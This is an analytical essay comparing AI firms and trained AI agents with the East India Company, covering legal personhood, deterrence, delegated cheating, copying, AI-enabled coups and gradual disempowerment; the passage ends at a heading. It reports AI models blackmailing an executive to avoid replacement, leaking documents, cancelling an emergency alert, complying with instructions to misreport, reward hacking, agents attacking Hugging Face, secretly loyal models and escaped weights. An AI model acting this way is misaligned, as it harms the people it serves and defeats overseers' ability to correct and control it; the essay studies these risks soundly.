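Milei sees a contradiction here, because an AI executive for which bankruptcy is death has more to lose than a human does and should be more careful. Whether he is right depends on how close the company is to failing. While the cold-storage company is doing well, an AI agent trying to keep it in business would turn the temperature down, even against the investor's interest. After the medicines spoil, the company is certain to fail unless it finds $8 million. Suppose the agent can stake the remaining $2 million on a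 trade that has a 10 per cent chance of paying $10 million. The trade is bad for the hospitals, because it turns $2 million into $1 million on average, but it gives the company a one in ten chance of surviving instead of none.

Human executives gamble with failing companies for the same reason, and the threat of prison helps restrain them. Milei correctly writes that nobody proposed abolishing corporate structures after Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. But the American response relied heavily on having people to punish. A court sent Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, to prison for more than a decade. Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally and made it a crime to knowingly certify false ones.

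Milei and Harari both assume that an AI agent would care whether its company survived. OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, which suggests that an AI agent may have no such attachment. If so, fear of bankruptcy or prison would not restrain it, and its behavior would depend on its training and its supervisors. Sturzenegger told the Senate there was no reason to think AI would be less safe than a human. He also said that nobody knew whether the scheme would work, but that Argentina should try it.

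### Rights for the AI system itself

Milei wants to attract investment. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems some rights could make people safer.

Salib and Goldstein begin with people and a capable AI system that have different goals. The people want to switch the system off or retrain it, so the system, like Russell's coffee robot, has a reason to disable them first. The people can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act sooner. Each side does better by striking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, but no political rights. Both sides could then profit from repeated trade, which a fight would end. If a successful strike were worth 10 to the AI system and trade were worth 1 a month, the system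 would do better to keep the peace if it expected trade to last more than ten months.

The history of the English Company partly supports this argument, since trade kept the peace while the Company was weak. It paid Aurangzeb's fine because the trade was worth more to it than the quarrel. By 1763 it had an army, and it fought Mir Qasim instead. An AI system that became strong enough to take what it had been buying would also have less reason to keep paying, and by then it might own a good deal of property.

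The Argentine bill would do little for Salib and Goldstein's purpose of giving AI systems a stake in keeping the peace. An automated company's profits go to its shareholders, so the AI system that runs it earns nothing and has no such stake. A company with no human shareholders, as in Milei's article, would come closer, since the system would at least control the company's earnings.

Chesterman, whose *Silicon Sovereigns* compares technology firms with the East India Company, had earlier doubted the case for AI personhood in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020). He accepts there that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as it does with companies. But he argues that existing legal persons can usually be held responsible for what the system does, and that they would be tempted to shift their risks to the system if it became a legal person too.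 In 2017, the European Parliament suggested the status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. According to Pérez Escolar's *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), EU law has set that option aside for now.

Brakel worries most about copying. Human officers limited how fast the Dutch company could act, whereas an AI system can make thousands of copies of itself overnight, all with much the same interests. He distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which adds the vote and free speech, and he thinks copying makes the thick kind especially dangerous. The distinction is less firm than he suggests, because he puts companies on the thin side even though the US Supreme Court has protected their political spending as free speech since 2010. Copying would also be a problem under thin personhood alone, because an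 AI system that ran a thousand small companies could spread its risks so that none of them had enough money to pay for a disaster.

Public opinion in the United States supports Brakel's position. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024.

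These laws would stop a court in Boise from treating a chatbot as a person. They would probably not stop an Argentine automated company from doing business there, because the legal person is the company, and American states generally recognise companies from abroad. A rule about who may sit on the board would be more effective. Delaware's corporation law already requires every director to be a natural person, although this requirement does not extend to limited liability companies.

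## How a company staffed by people differs from a trained agent

Delaware's requirement that directors be human is useful only if people in a company do something that an AI agent in the same role would not. LeCun claims that law can manage AI systems as it manages companies, but the methods that work on companies may depend on the people inside them. A company differs from a trained agent (an AI agent whose aims come from training) in at least six ways, not all of which make the AI agent more dangerous.

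### Where the aims come from

Clive and Hastings both joined the Company as clerks in their teens. Families, schools and churches had already shaped their motives, and the directors could only add incentives such as pay, promotion and threats. But the directors could predict those motives fairly well. Adam Smith never went to Bengal, but he worked out how the Company's clerks there would behave because he knew they wanted to make money and go home.

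Boeglin describes the legal tools for controlling human delegates, including limits on their authority, duties of loyalty and obedience, and penalties. He imagines a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for 30 May 2027, the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best hotel with a free room charges $1,000. A human assistant would probably guess whether her employer wanted to see the race or avoid the crowds, and would ask if she could not tell. She would also know, without being told, not to blackmail the hotelier into lowering the price. Boeglin thinks developers could teach AI systems the legal concepts that cover such cases, so that law would act as a "coach" as well as an "umpire".

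In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the model's attempts at a task, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score rewards the wrong behaviour, the model learns it, as happened when an OpenAI agent earned a high reward for copying software it was supposed to recreate.

A developer therefore has more influence over its model's aims than any employer has over a clerk's, but knows less about what those aims are. In principle, that influence could make an AI agent much safer than a clerk, since the agent need not want to get rich. At present the agent is probably more dangerous, because an employer who knows that a clerk is greedy can check the accounts, while a developer unsure of its model's aims has less idea what to check.

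### Instructions to cheat

An order in a company has to pass through people, and any of them can object. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and language models object. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each one, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and always reporting a six earned 60.

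Two studies looked at what principals ask for. Among participants who reported their own rolls, 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to simple software, and how they gave their instructions made a large difference:

- When they had to write an explicit rule for each number, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
- When they chose a set of examples for the software to learn from, about half did.
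- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

The last figure looks worse than it is, because the dial had seven settings and any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But the pattern held when the researchers measured the size of the lies. People seem to find it easier to ask for profit than to spell out a fraud. During the Bengal famine, the Company's directors could similarly demand revenue without writing down how to get it from starving people.

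In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, and 975 other people acted as their delegates. These human delegates could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the principal wanted, so honesty cost them money if the principal wanted lies. The machine delegates were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A further study used a tax instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross.

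Human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while machines carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and about 95 per cent in the dice task. Differences in the instructions explain little of this gap, because principals asked humans and machines for much the same thing. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of income on average and humans to declare 85 per cent. In the dice task, there was no clear difference in what they asked for. The gap came mainly from the machines' greater compliance.

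Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. In the dice task, GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to all of them. The other three still usually cheated unless the warning flatly prohibited misreporting and came at the end of the user's message, where a dishonest user would be very unlikely to put it.

These experiments probably overstate how often employees refuse. The human delegates were strangers who risked only 50 cents, whereas a clerk in Calcutta who defied his council risked his career, months of travel from home. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently. But the explanation Köbis and colleagues offer does not depend on a model's age. Most people are morally reluctant to cheat for someone else, and a model is reluctant only if training has built in something similar.

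Employees can also leak information or resign. In 2026 OpenAI employees told reporters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the attack on a wiki, and in 2023 employees brought back the company's chief executive by threatening to resign. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them tried to alert a human. An AI agent normally has no other employer to go to and no reporter to contact. Outsiders who depend on insiders for warnings are therefore worse off with AI agents, unless developers train the agents to report wrongdoing and give them a channel for doing so.

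### A model that turns on its employer

Models can also be disloyal. *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in 2025, tested 16 models from several developers by having them handle email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. In other scenarios, models passed confidential documents to a competitor or cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

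*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's main conclusions. Anthropic found that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to work against the company using them when they had enough autonomy and something stood in the way of their goals. It compares them with an "insider threat", a trusted employee who turns against the company, and attributes the behaviour to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion.

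The setting was very artificial. The researchers placed the affair where the model would find it and deliberately left it few other ways to protect its position. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote that it was probably in a test, and it resorted to blackmail in under 7 per cent of those runs, compared with 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real. This might mean that tests make models look better behaved than they are.

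Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. Its percentages are also a poor guide to the models of 2026, which were trained differently. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about recent models because the victim was real, although the agents were mostly seeking information about a scorer and had no position to defend.

A model could be too obedient in Köbis's experiments and disloyal in Anthropic's without contradiction. The Company's servants were both too obedient and disloyal, since they kept collecting the directors' taxes during a famine but also accepted presents the directors had told them to refuse.

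### One hundred people and one hundred copies

Suppose a scheme needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13 per cent. If they are replaced with 100 copies of one model that has the same 2 per cent chance of refusing, and the copies decide identically, the chance that all of them comply is 98 per cent. This is partly why some researchers fear that a small group could stage a coup with loyal AI systems.

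The advantage reverses if the scheme needs only one willing delegate, for example to falsify a set of accounts. Suppose everyone is now much more scrupulous and refuses 98 per cent of the time. A dishonest manager who can ask 100 people will find at least one accomplice with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If he asks 100 identical copies, he succeeds only 2 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the scheme goes ahead | 100 people who decide independently | 100 copies that decide identically |
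|---|---|---|
| Everyone must comply, and each refuses 2% of the time | 13% | 98% |
| One accomplice is enough, and each refuses 98% of the time | 87% | 2% |

A well-trained refusal is more valuable in a model than in a workforce because every copy of the model shares it. A company with 100,000 mostly honest employees will still have a few who take bribes.

In the first row, the calculation exaggerates how much protection people give. A plotter who needed any 90 of the 100 people would almost always succeed, since on average only two refuse. People also influence each other. Some 200 of Clive's officers agreed to resign together in 1766, and the rebellion of 1857 spread from regiment to regiment.

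Copies of a model do not always make the same decision. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to attack Hugging Face while copies of the same model joined in. If 100 copies made one shared decision half the time and decided independently the other half, the 98 per cent in the first row would fall to about 56 per cent.

This variation is dangerous in the second row because a user can ask again. A model that refuses at random 98 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts, the same as for the 100 people. And if somebody finds wording that reliably gets round the refusal, it will work on every copy.

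### Whether a company is one agent

LeCun's comparison, like the system reading, treats a company as something with aims of its own. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says this is roughly right, since companies make decisions and act to achieve goals. But he warns that a company's stated goals may differ from the ones it pursues. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* goes further, pointing out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that investors had noticed for years. A single mind intent on profit would have corrected the mistake sooner.

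The East India Company was barely a single agent. Its shareholders wanted dividends, its clerks wanted to trade for themselves and its officers wanted allowances, often at each other's expense. The Company still conquered Bengal, so an organisation can evidently conquer a country without its members sharing a goal.

The quarrels helped Parliament find out what was going on. Philip Francis, one of the three councillors who outvoted Hastings in Calcutta, went home and gave Burke much of his material for the prosecution. In a human organisation, people who lose an argument often have a reason to talk to outsiders.

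Copies of one model have fewer reasons for conflict than a company's employees do, because they have no separate fortunes or families. They can also pool what they know more easily, because one copy can read another's entire record instead of relying on an explanation, as employees must. A commenter on *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* argues that people differ so much partly because they can't merge their lifetimes of experience, and that this limit is far weaker for AI.

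Agents that share aims can still fail to coordinate, as when OpenAI's agents overwrote each other's work. Another commenter in the same discussion thinks an AI system working in a billion different settings could do terrible harm overall even if every copy were trying to do good.

If the AI agents share a bad aim, their unity makes them more dangerous, since no losing faction will inform on the rest. But it also helps investigators, because what they learn from studying one copy in a laboratory probably applies to the others. Parliament did not have this advantage with the Company, since it could not have learned much about Francis by studying Hastings.

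### Speed and copying

Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system does in a given time, from latency, the time a single item takes. A disk sent by post carries an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive, so it has high throughput and high latency. Similarly, a company with ten thousand employees can do an enormous amount of work in a week, but a single decision still has to wait for the people who make it, and often for a meeting. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies. AI systems could have both high throughput and low latency.

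The Company's history suggests that an agent's speed relative to its supervisors matters more than its absolute speed. The council at Calcutta was slow by modern standards, but it acted much faster than mail could reach London, just as OpenAI's agents acted faster than their supervisors in July 2026.

AI agents can also multiply much faster than a company's staff. The Company's Indian army took 42 years, from 1763 to 1805, to grow about eightfold, because officers had to recruit, drill and pay every man. A developer can run eight times as many copies of a model as soon as it has enough computers. In speed and copying, the AI agent is more dangerous than a company staffed by people, although a company that used AI agents would gain the same advantages.

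### Kasparov against the World

Critics of LeCun cite Kasparov's 1999 game against the World to show that a company need not be much cleverer than its best employee. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part in the game, which lasted four months and 62 moves.

The group lost, but Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Nielsen (2007), in *Kasparov versus the World*, quotes him calling it the greatest game in the history of chess. He was also reading the online forum where his opponents discussed their moves. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, but by voting, and with advice from strong players, they came fairly close to matching the best player in the world. The game is evidence that a group can greatly outperform its average member, and some evidence that it cannot easily outperform the best individual.

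Miles illustrates the limit with a model in which each person suggests an idea and the group picks the best one. The ideas average 100 in quality, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. Miles says that the best of 100 ideas would average about 125 and the best of 1,000 about 135, but those figures fit a standard deviation of roughly 10. With 20, the averages would be about 150 and 165. The first 100 people would then add 50 points and the next 900 only 15, so the returns still diminish, as he says. The best idea from everyone on Earth would average about 230.

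Real companies would do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, partly through a move that an expert commentator thought was a mistake. Miles thinks a company playing Go would have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

AI Impacts reviewed seven studies of groups, most of which found that groups beat individuals. In a 1932 study, four people working together solved logic problems more often than people working alone, partly because they caught each other's errors. But in a 1952 study, groups of four were no better at Twenty Questions than pairs, and in a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at composing them. The studies mostly tested very small groups on puzzles, so they are weak evidence about a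 firm with 40,000 employees.

The main objection to the chess example is that most work is unlike chess. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* points out that 50,000 chess players still get only one move per turn, while 50,000 workers can take 50,000 actions at once. Making electric cars therefore scales more like an army than like a chess game. Another commenter replied that a company can do many things faster than one person, but can't find a clever loophole in corporate law any faster. This is only partly right, because a firm can have 100 lawyers read 100 different statutes, though each lawyer still has to spot the loophole alone.

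AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses three categories of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Companies come close to collective superintelligence, since they can divide huge jobs, such as designing a smartphone or running thousands of coffee shops, among many people. They lack speed superintelligence, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

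Legislators have always dealt with organisations whose plans a clever official could in principle understand, which weakens LeCun's premise that companies are superhuman. Officials may not be able to understand a future AI system's plans. But this difference offers little reassurance about AI systems that are no cleverer than the best people, because the East India Company won Bengal with money, drilled troops and local allies, all of which can be scaled up, like a car factory's output, without greater intelligence.

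### What punishment can deter

The dice experiments suggest adding a term, *m*, to the earlier model for the delegate's moral reluctance to stray. A delegate then holds back if its expected loss from being caught plus this reluctance (*pL* + *m*) is greater than its gain, *g*. Participants who reported their own rolls could gain 25 cents by lying and faced no penalty, yet 95 per cent of them were honest, so for most people *m* was probably worth more than 25 cents. Some of them may have suspected that the researchers could check, because the rolls appeared on a screen. A large enough gain can still outweigh conscience. The presents in Bengal were worth many thousands of pounds, and few councillors turned them down.

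A fine or a prison sentence raises *L* for an employee. For OpenAI's agents in July, *L* was close to zero, so only *m* could have restrained them, and their training determined *m*. Courts and regulators are used to raising *L*, so most of their experience with companies is of little use for restraining the AI agent itself, although they can still punish the people who train and deploy it.

Anthropic's blackmail scenario suggests that developers should be cautious about giving AI agents something to lose. The model there had something to lose, and the threat of replacement led it to blackmail the person making the threat. An agent that is indifferent to replacement cannot be deterred by it, but it also has no reason to resist. Indifference is probably safer if the developer can switch the agent off.

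Human principals are easier to deter in one respect when their agents are AIs. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. When the House of Commons asked Clive about the forged signature on Omichund's treaty, he cited a conversation with Watson, who had been dead for 15 years and could not confirm or deny it. METR, by contrast, was able to read what OpenAI's agents had written while they planned their attack, and a court could likewise read a dishonest user's instructions. Such records raise *p*, but only if the company keeps them and somebody reads them.

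### Shutting each one down

When Parliament took India away from the East India Company in 1858, many of the Company's soldiers and officials went to work for the Crown. People keep what they know after their company closes and its contracts end.

A developer can switch off an AI agent far more quickly than anyone could shut down the East India Company, at least while the developer controls the computers. OpenAI deactivated its research model within days of connecting it to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic withdrew Fable in an evening. A developer can also retrain a model in weeks, while Parliament took most of a century to reform the Company. Retraining might only teach a model to hide the aim that caused the trouble, but reforming people carries a similar risk, since the Company's employees also learned to be more discreet.

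The advantage disappears if a copy gets out. AI Impacts observes that physical barriers contain people more reliably than they contain software. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who steals them can restart the entire system exactly as it was. By contrast, a rival who hired ten of the Company's clerks in 1858 would have gained only those clerks, not the whole organization. Some developers publish their models' weights, and no government order can then recall every copy.

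An escaped copy would still need powerful chips and electricity to run, and running many copies would take many more chips. Governments can find a large data centre more easily than a hard drive, so they might be able to limit what the copy could do even if they couldn't delete it. That would fail if the data centre's owners wanted the copy to keep running, as the rulers of Oudh wanted the Company's brigade to stay when their neighbours threatened them.

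## What goes wrong when the two readings are mixed

Companies and trained agents respond to different kinds of control, so an argument that begins with AI firms and ends with AI systems needs an extra step, which people often leave out. Omitting it can lead to at least four errors: treating evidence about a firm as evidence about its software, offering a remedy for one problem that works only on the other, mistaking dependence on a supplier for control by the supplier's machines, and looking for a rebellion when nobody has disobeyed.

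### Lobbying and hacking as evidence

A simple version of the first error is to conclude that AI is already seeking power because AI companies, like the East India Company, are spending heavily on politics. The premise is well supported. Platformer's August 2026 column *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. But Meta's executives are the ones seeking influence, so the spending doesn't show that its models are seeking power.

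Evidence should raise our confidence in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that Meta's models would seek power if they could, and we then learn that Meta lobbies. Oil and tobacco companies also lobby, and their products have no aims, so Meta would probably lobby whatever its models were like. If the chance of lobbying is 95 per cent either way, the probability that the models would seek power is now (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95), which is still 10 per cent.

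The same mistake can be made in the other direction, by treating what an AI system does as evidence of its maker's power. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is weak evidence that OpenAI is becoming a power nobody can restrain. OpenAI did not want the attack and gained nothing from it, and software that a firm cannot direct is a poor tool for ruling anybody. OpenAI's own conduct is better evidence of its power, especially during the weeks when it knew about the Medicare breach and the Australian government did not.

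The same event can be bad news under the firm reading and good news under the system reading. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. In an online discussion of it, a commenter imagined that someone had ordered AI systems to take over a country and that they had then handed the power to him. The commenter observed that this would suggest "alignment is working", but the country's citizens would still be ruled by someone who had seized power.

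Lobbying can still bear on the system reading if a critic explains how it affects the risk from AI systems. For example, if Meta's money defeated a law that required tests for hidden aims, a misaligned model would be more likely to reach the public. The critic would have to show that the law would have worked, but wouldn't have to claim that any model wanted it defeated.

### Obedient systems and coups

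Making AI systems obedient is a natural response to the fear that they could become independent powers, but it would not necessarily prevent a human takeover.

Most coups need soldiers to carry them out and officials to run the country afterwards, and enough refusals can stop them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought and one of the authors of *AI-Enabled Coups*, made this point in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She expects AI to let a small group carry out enormous projects without asking many other people to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes by which this could lead to a coup:

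1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his personal orders. He can then cancel an election without persuading any general to support him.
2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its customers. The army buys it, and the model may also help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them.
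3. **Exclusive access.** A few people control systems that are far better than anybody else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use them before others can catch up.

Better obedience would help the usurper on all three routes. It would matter most on the first, where a disobedient AI army might have refused to fire. On the second, the generals would think the system obeyed them when it actually obeyed the usurper. Copies of a model that share a loyalty could also all comply or all refuse together.

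Anyone who argues for obedience therefore has to specify whose orders the system should follow and which orders it should refuse no matter who gives them. A military model could, for instance, refuse to help suspend an election even if the president and the developer's chief executive both told it to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such rules. They also recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to advanced capabilities.

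Alignment research is still necessary, because a developer that cannot reliably shape a model's aims cannot reliably train it to refuse to help with a coup. But choosing which aims to train into the model is a political decision, and a more reliable training method would help a usurper as much as a legislature.

Hadshar warns that a good measure against one kind of usurper may help another. If auditors made it impossible for company executives to plant secret loyalties, the head of state might have a better chance of seizing power. She therefore prefers measures that help in several scenarios, such as giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI systems, so that the executive branch is not the only part of government with them.

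### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg proposed a remedy in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, which is to give superintelligence to everybody. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

Zuckerberg thinks a single superintelligence could never be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He relies on a balance of power for safety instead. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when he was in the wrong, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are today.

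He applies the same reasoning to AI systems that might escape human control. Many agents serving different people would check one another, and he would like several leading laboratories to build models with different values. He thinks it would be most dangerous for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them private, because nothing outside could then check them.

This is a serious answer to power concentration. It would keep anyone from using exclusive access to AI to stage a coup, at least if the public's systems were nearly as good as the usurper's. It could also help against a misaligned system, since people could use other capable systems to detect and resist it. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which he says relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities.

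But the balance protects against misalignment only if the agents serve their owners and do not all fail in the same way. If a billion people each owned an agent, but all the agents ran on one model with a hidden flaw, every agent would have that flaw regardless of who owned it.

Zuckerberg replies that people will not trust an agent with their money and messages if it acts against them, so developers will have solved alignment by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents. But an agent's popularity is weak evidence that it is aligned. Users can judge what it does for them today, but Russell's coffee robot would also behave well while it could not get away with behaving badly.

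Zuckerberg also raises the harder problem that a self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times more intelligence out of the same computers. If it runs on a share *f* of the world's computing power and keeps the discovery to itself, it has the equivalent of 100*f*, against 1 − *f* for everyone else. Its effective computing power exceeds everyone else's combined once *f* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

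He proposes that companies devote a "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals, and only enough to self-improvement to stay competitive. In this example, a majority would not be nearly enough, because with 5 per cent of the computers the self-improving system would have the equivalent of 500 units to everyone else's 95. His proposal works if people's agents also get the improvement, or if several rival systems achieve it at about the same time and do not join forces. He mentions the second possibility, but adds that it is not clear anyone can expect such systems to be benevolent.

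Platformer objects that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when labs cannot yet reliably control their systems even in tests. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, agrees with Zuckerberg that concentrated AI power is terrifying. But he points out that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack, which people might not get the chance to learn from.

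The criticism is slightly too strong, because Zuckerberg does discuss losing control of AI. He wants laboratories to watch a self-improving system's objectives carefully and to coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. This proposal is close to LeCun's view that engineers will get enough warning, and it has the same weakness. It also depends on the laboratories acting on the warning, although Zuckerberg thinks delaying American models by even a month could be dangerous.

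Wide distribution is therefore a remedy for monopoly. It would remedy misalignment only if independent developers built the systems, the systems had different flaws, and somebody could examine a model's aims before a billion people relied on it.

### Depending on a supplier

Giving people access to AI is also different from giving them control over it. Meta's free agents would presumably run in Meta's data centres. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not read a user's information, but Meta could still change the agent or stop offering it. He also promises to resume releasing some open models, which users can run for themselves.

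People sometimes describe this kind of dependence as control by AI. They might say that a machine now rules a tax office that cannot process a return without its AI system. Judging that claim requires knowing who could change the system's conduct and who could withdraw it.

| Arrangement | Who could change its conduct? | Who could withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier runs the model on its own computers | The supplier | The supplier, or a government with power over the supplier |
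| The tax office runs an open model on its own computers | The tax office, if it employs the right engineers | The tax office |
| An executive has secretly trained the supplier's model to be loyal to him | The executive, and others if they discover the loyalty | The supplier or the tax office, if they notice in time |
| A copy has escaped and runs on computers that nobody can trace | Nobody | Nobody, until someone finds the computers |

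In the first three rows, people still have the power, although they may be the wrong people. The tax office in the first row resembles Oudh, which depended on the Company's troops under a subsidiary alliance. That dependence gave power to the Company, not to the muskets its troops carried. Only the last row fits the claim that an AI system is in charge, and even there the copy controls only itself until it gains money, allies or access to something important.

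The distinction affects what the tax office should do. A second supplier would help in the first row, but if nobody can change or withdraw the system, security staff have to find the computers.

The two questions are harder to answer when people have the authority to change a system but not the knowledge. Hadshar expects that journalists and judges will soon need AI systems to choose what they read, because so much information will appear so quickly. A judge could switch such a system off at any time, but she might never do so, because she would not know what it had left out and could not keep up without it. If the developer had biased the system deliberately, the developer would gain influence over her rulings. If the bias were accidental, her rulings might change without anyone intending it or even noticing.

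### Losing influence without a rebellion

The judge's situation doesn't fit a disobedient machine or a scheming firm very well. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies, and that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover.

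The argument begins with why these institutions serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, choosing what to buy and complaining. The rest is a side effect of institutions needing people. An army needs soldiers, a company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers who are alive and fairly productive. As AI takes over this work, the side effect disappears, and people's deliberate influence also weakens because they have less to bargain with.

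To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government gets $60 of every $100 of revenue from taxes on wages, and citizens demand a reform that would cost it $10. If they can threaten a strike that halves wages, conceding is cheaper, because the strike would cost the government $30. Now suppose AI does most of the work and taxes on wages supply only $4 of every $100. The same strike would cost the government $2, so it can ignore the citizens. This happens without any AI system disobeying anyone or any official breaking the law.

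Citizens would still have the vote, but Hadshar describes how it might become less useful in a country such as the United States. In this scenario, political parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help pick their candidates. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

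The three areas also affect each other. People with less economic influence find it harder to make the state protect their interests. If AI systems produce most of a society's culture, that culture might persuade people that it is sensible to hand over still more decisions. Companies and governments may also have good reason to automate before their rivals do, even if they would all prefer to slow down.

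People can lose influence without any AI system rebelling, so it is a mistake to infer that people are still in control because no system has rebelled, or that some system must have rebelled because people have lost influence.

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that this is a separate danger. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions of it either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. If he is right, the danger would fall under the system reading or the firm reading.

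Davidson's economic argument is that people can lose their wages and still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems had property rights and earned 60 of every 100 dollars, a 50 per cent tax on those earnings would leave humanity with 70 dollars, 30 from the tax and 40 from human-owned capital. He accepts that a small fraction of people would own most of this capital, so his argument does not rule out extreme inequality.

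He thinks ownership would protect human influence over culture as well, because AI systems would have to make things that people wanted to pay for. As for the state, he asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power. If developers had solved alignment, those people would have truthful advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everybody losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

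Defenders of the original argument reply that property and taxes depend on a state that keeps enforcing them. They also doubt that formal authority guarantees real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say over how the government spends the money. A critic answered that British kings lost their power by force, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. So although the monarchy shows that an office can outlive its power, it is a poor example of power being lost without a fight.

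They also disagree about culture. Davidson treats consumers' wishes as a limit on what AI systems produce, while his opponents say that culture forms those wishes. Some influential social media accounts belong to people with almost no money, and billionaires read them. Davidson replies that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. His opponents are not reassured, because the owners might be shareholders in a company competing to produce whatever gets the most clicks.

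Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. A government's AI systems could faithfully serve the government as an institution without serving the president or the public. Davidson asks why officials would not notice this and correct the systems. One reply is that leaders already ignore good advice, and might knowingly agree to let AI take over their domain in a century in exchange for wealth and power until then.

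Davidson thinks a version of the argument with mildly misaligned AI is worth considering. In his most favourable version, around 20 leading companies compete to sell systems that flatter their users and sometimes pursue aims of their own. People get used to this and prefer not to hear about the long-term harm. No system tries to seize power, but humanity's share of resources keeps shrinking. He expects any gradual process to give people more time to respond than a coup would.

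Davidson's doubts about total disempowerment are stronger than the case for it, because the people who argue it could happen have not described in much detail how the last powerful people would lose control. Their case is stronger for everyone else, and Davidson himself finds it much more convincing that most people could lose their influence through markets and competition while a few owners kept theirs. That outcome fits the firm reading, although no firm would have to plan it. Neither an audit for disobedient models nor a search for conspirators would detect it.

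### Secret use inside AI companies

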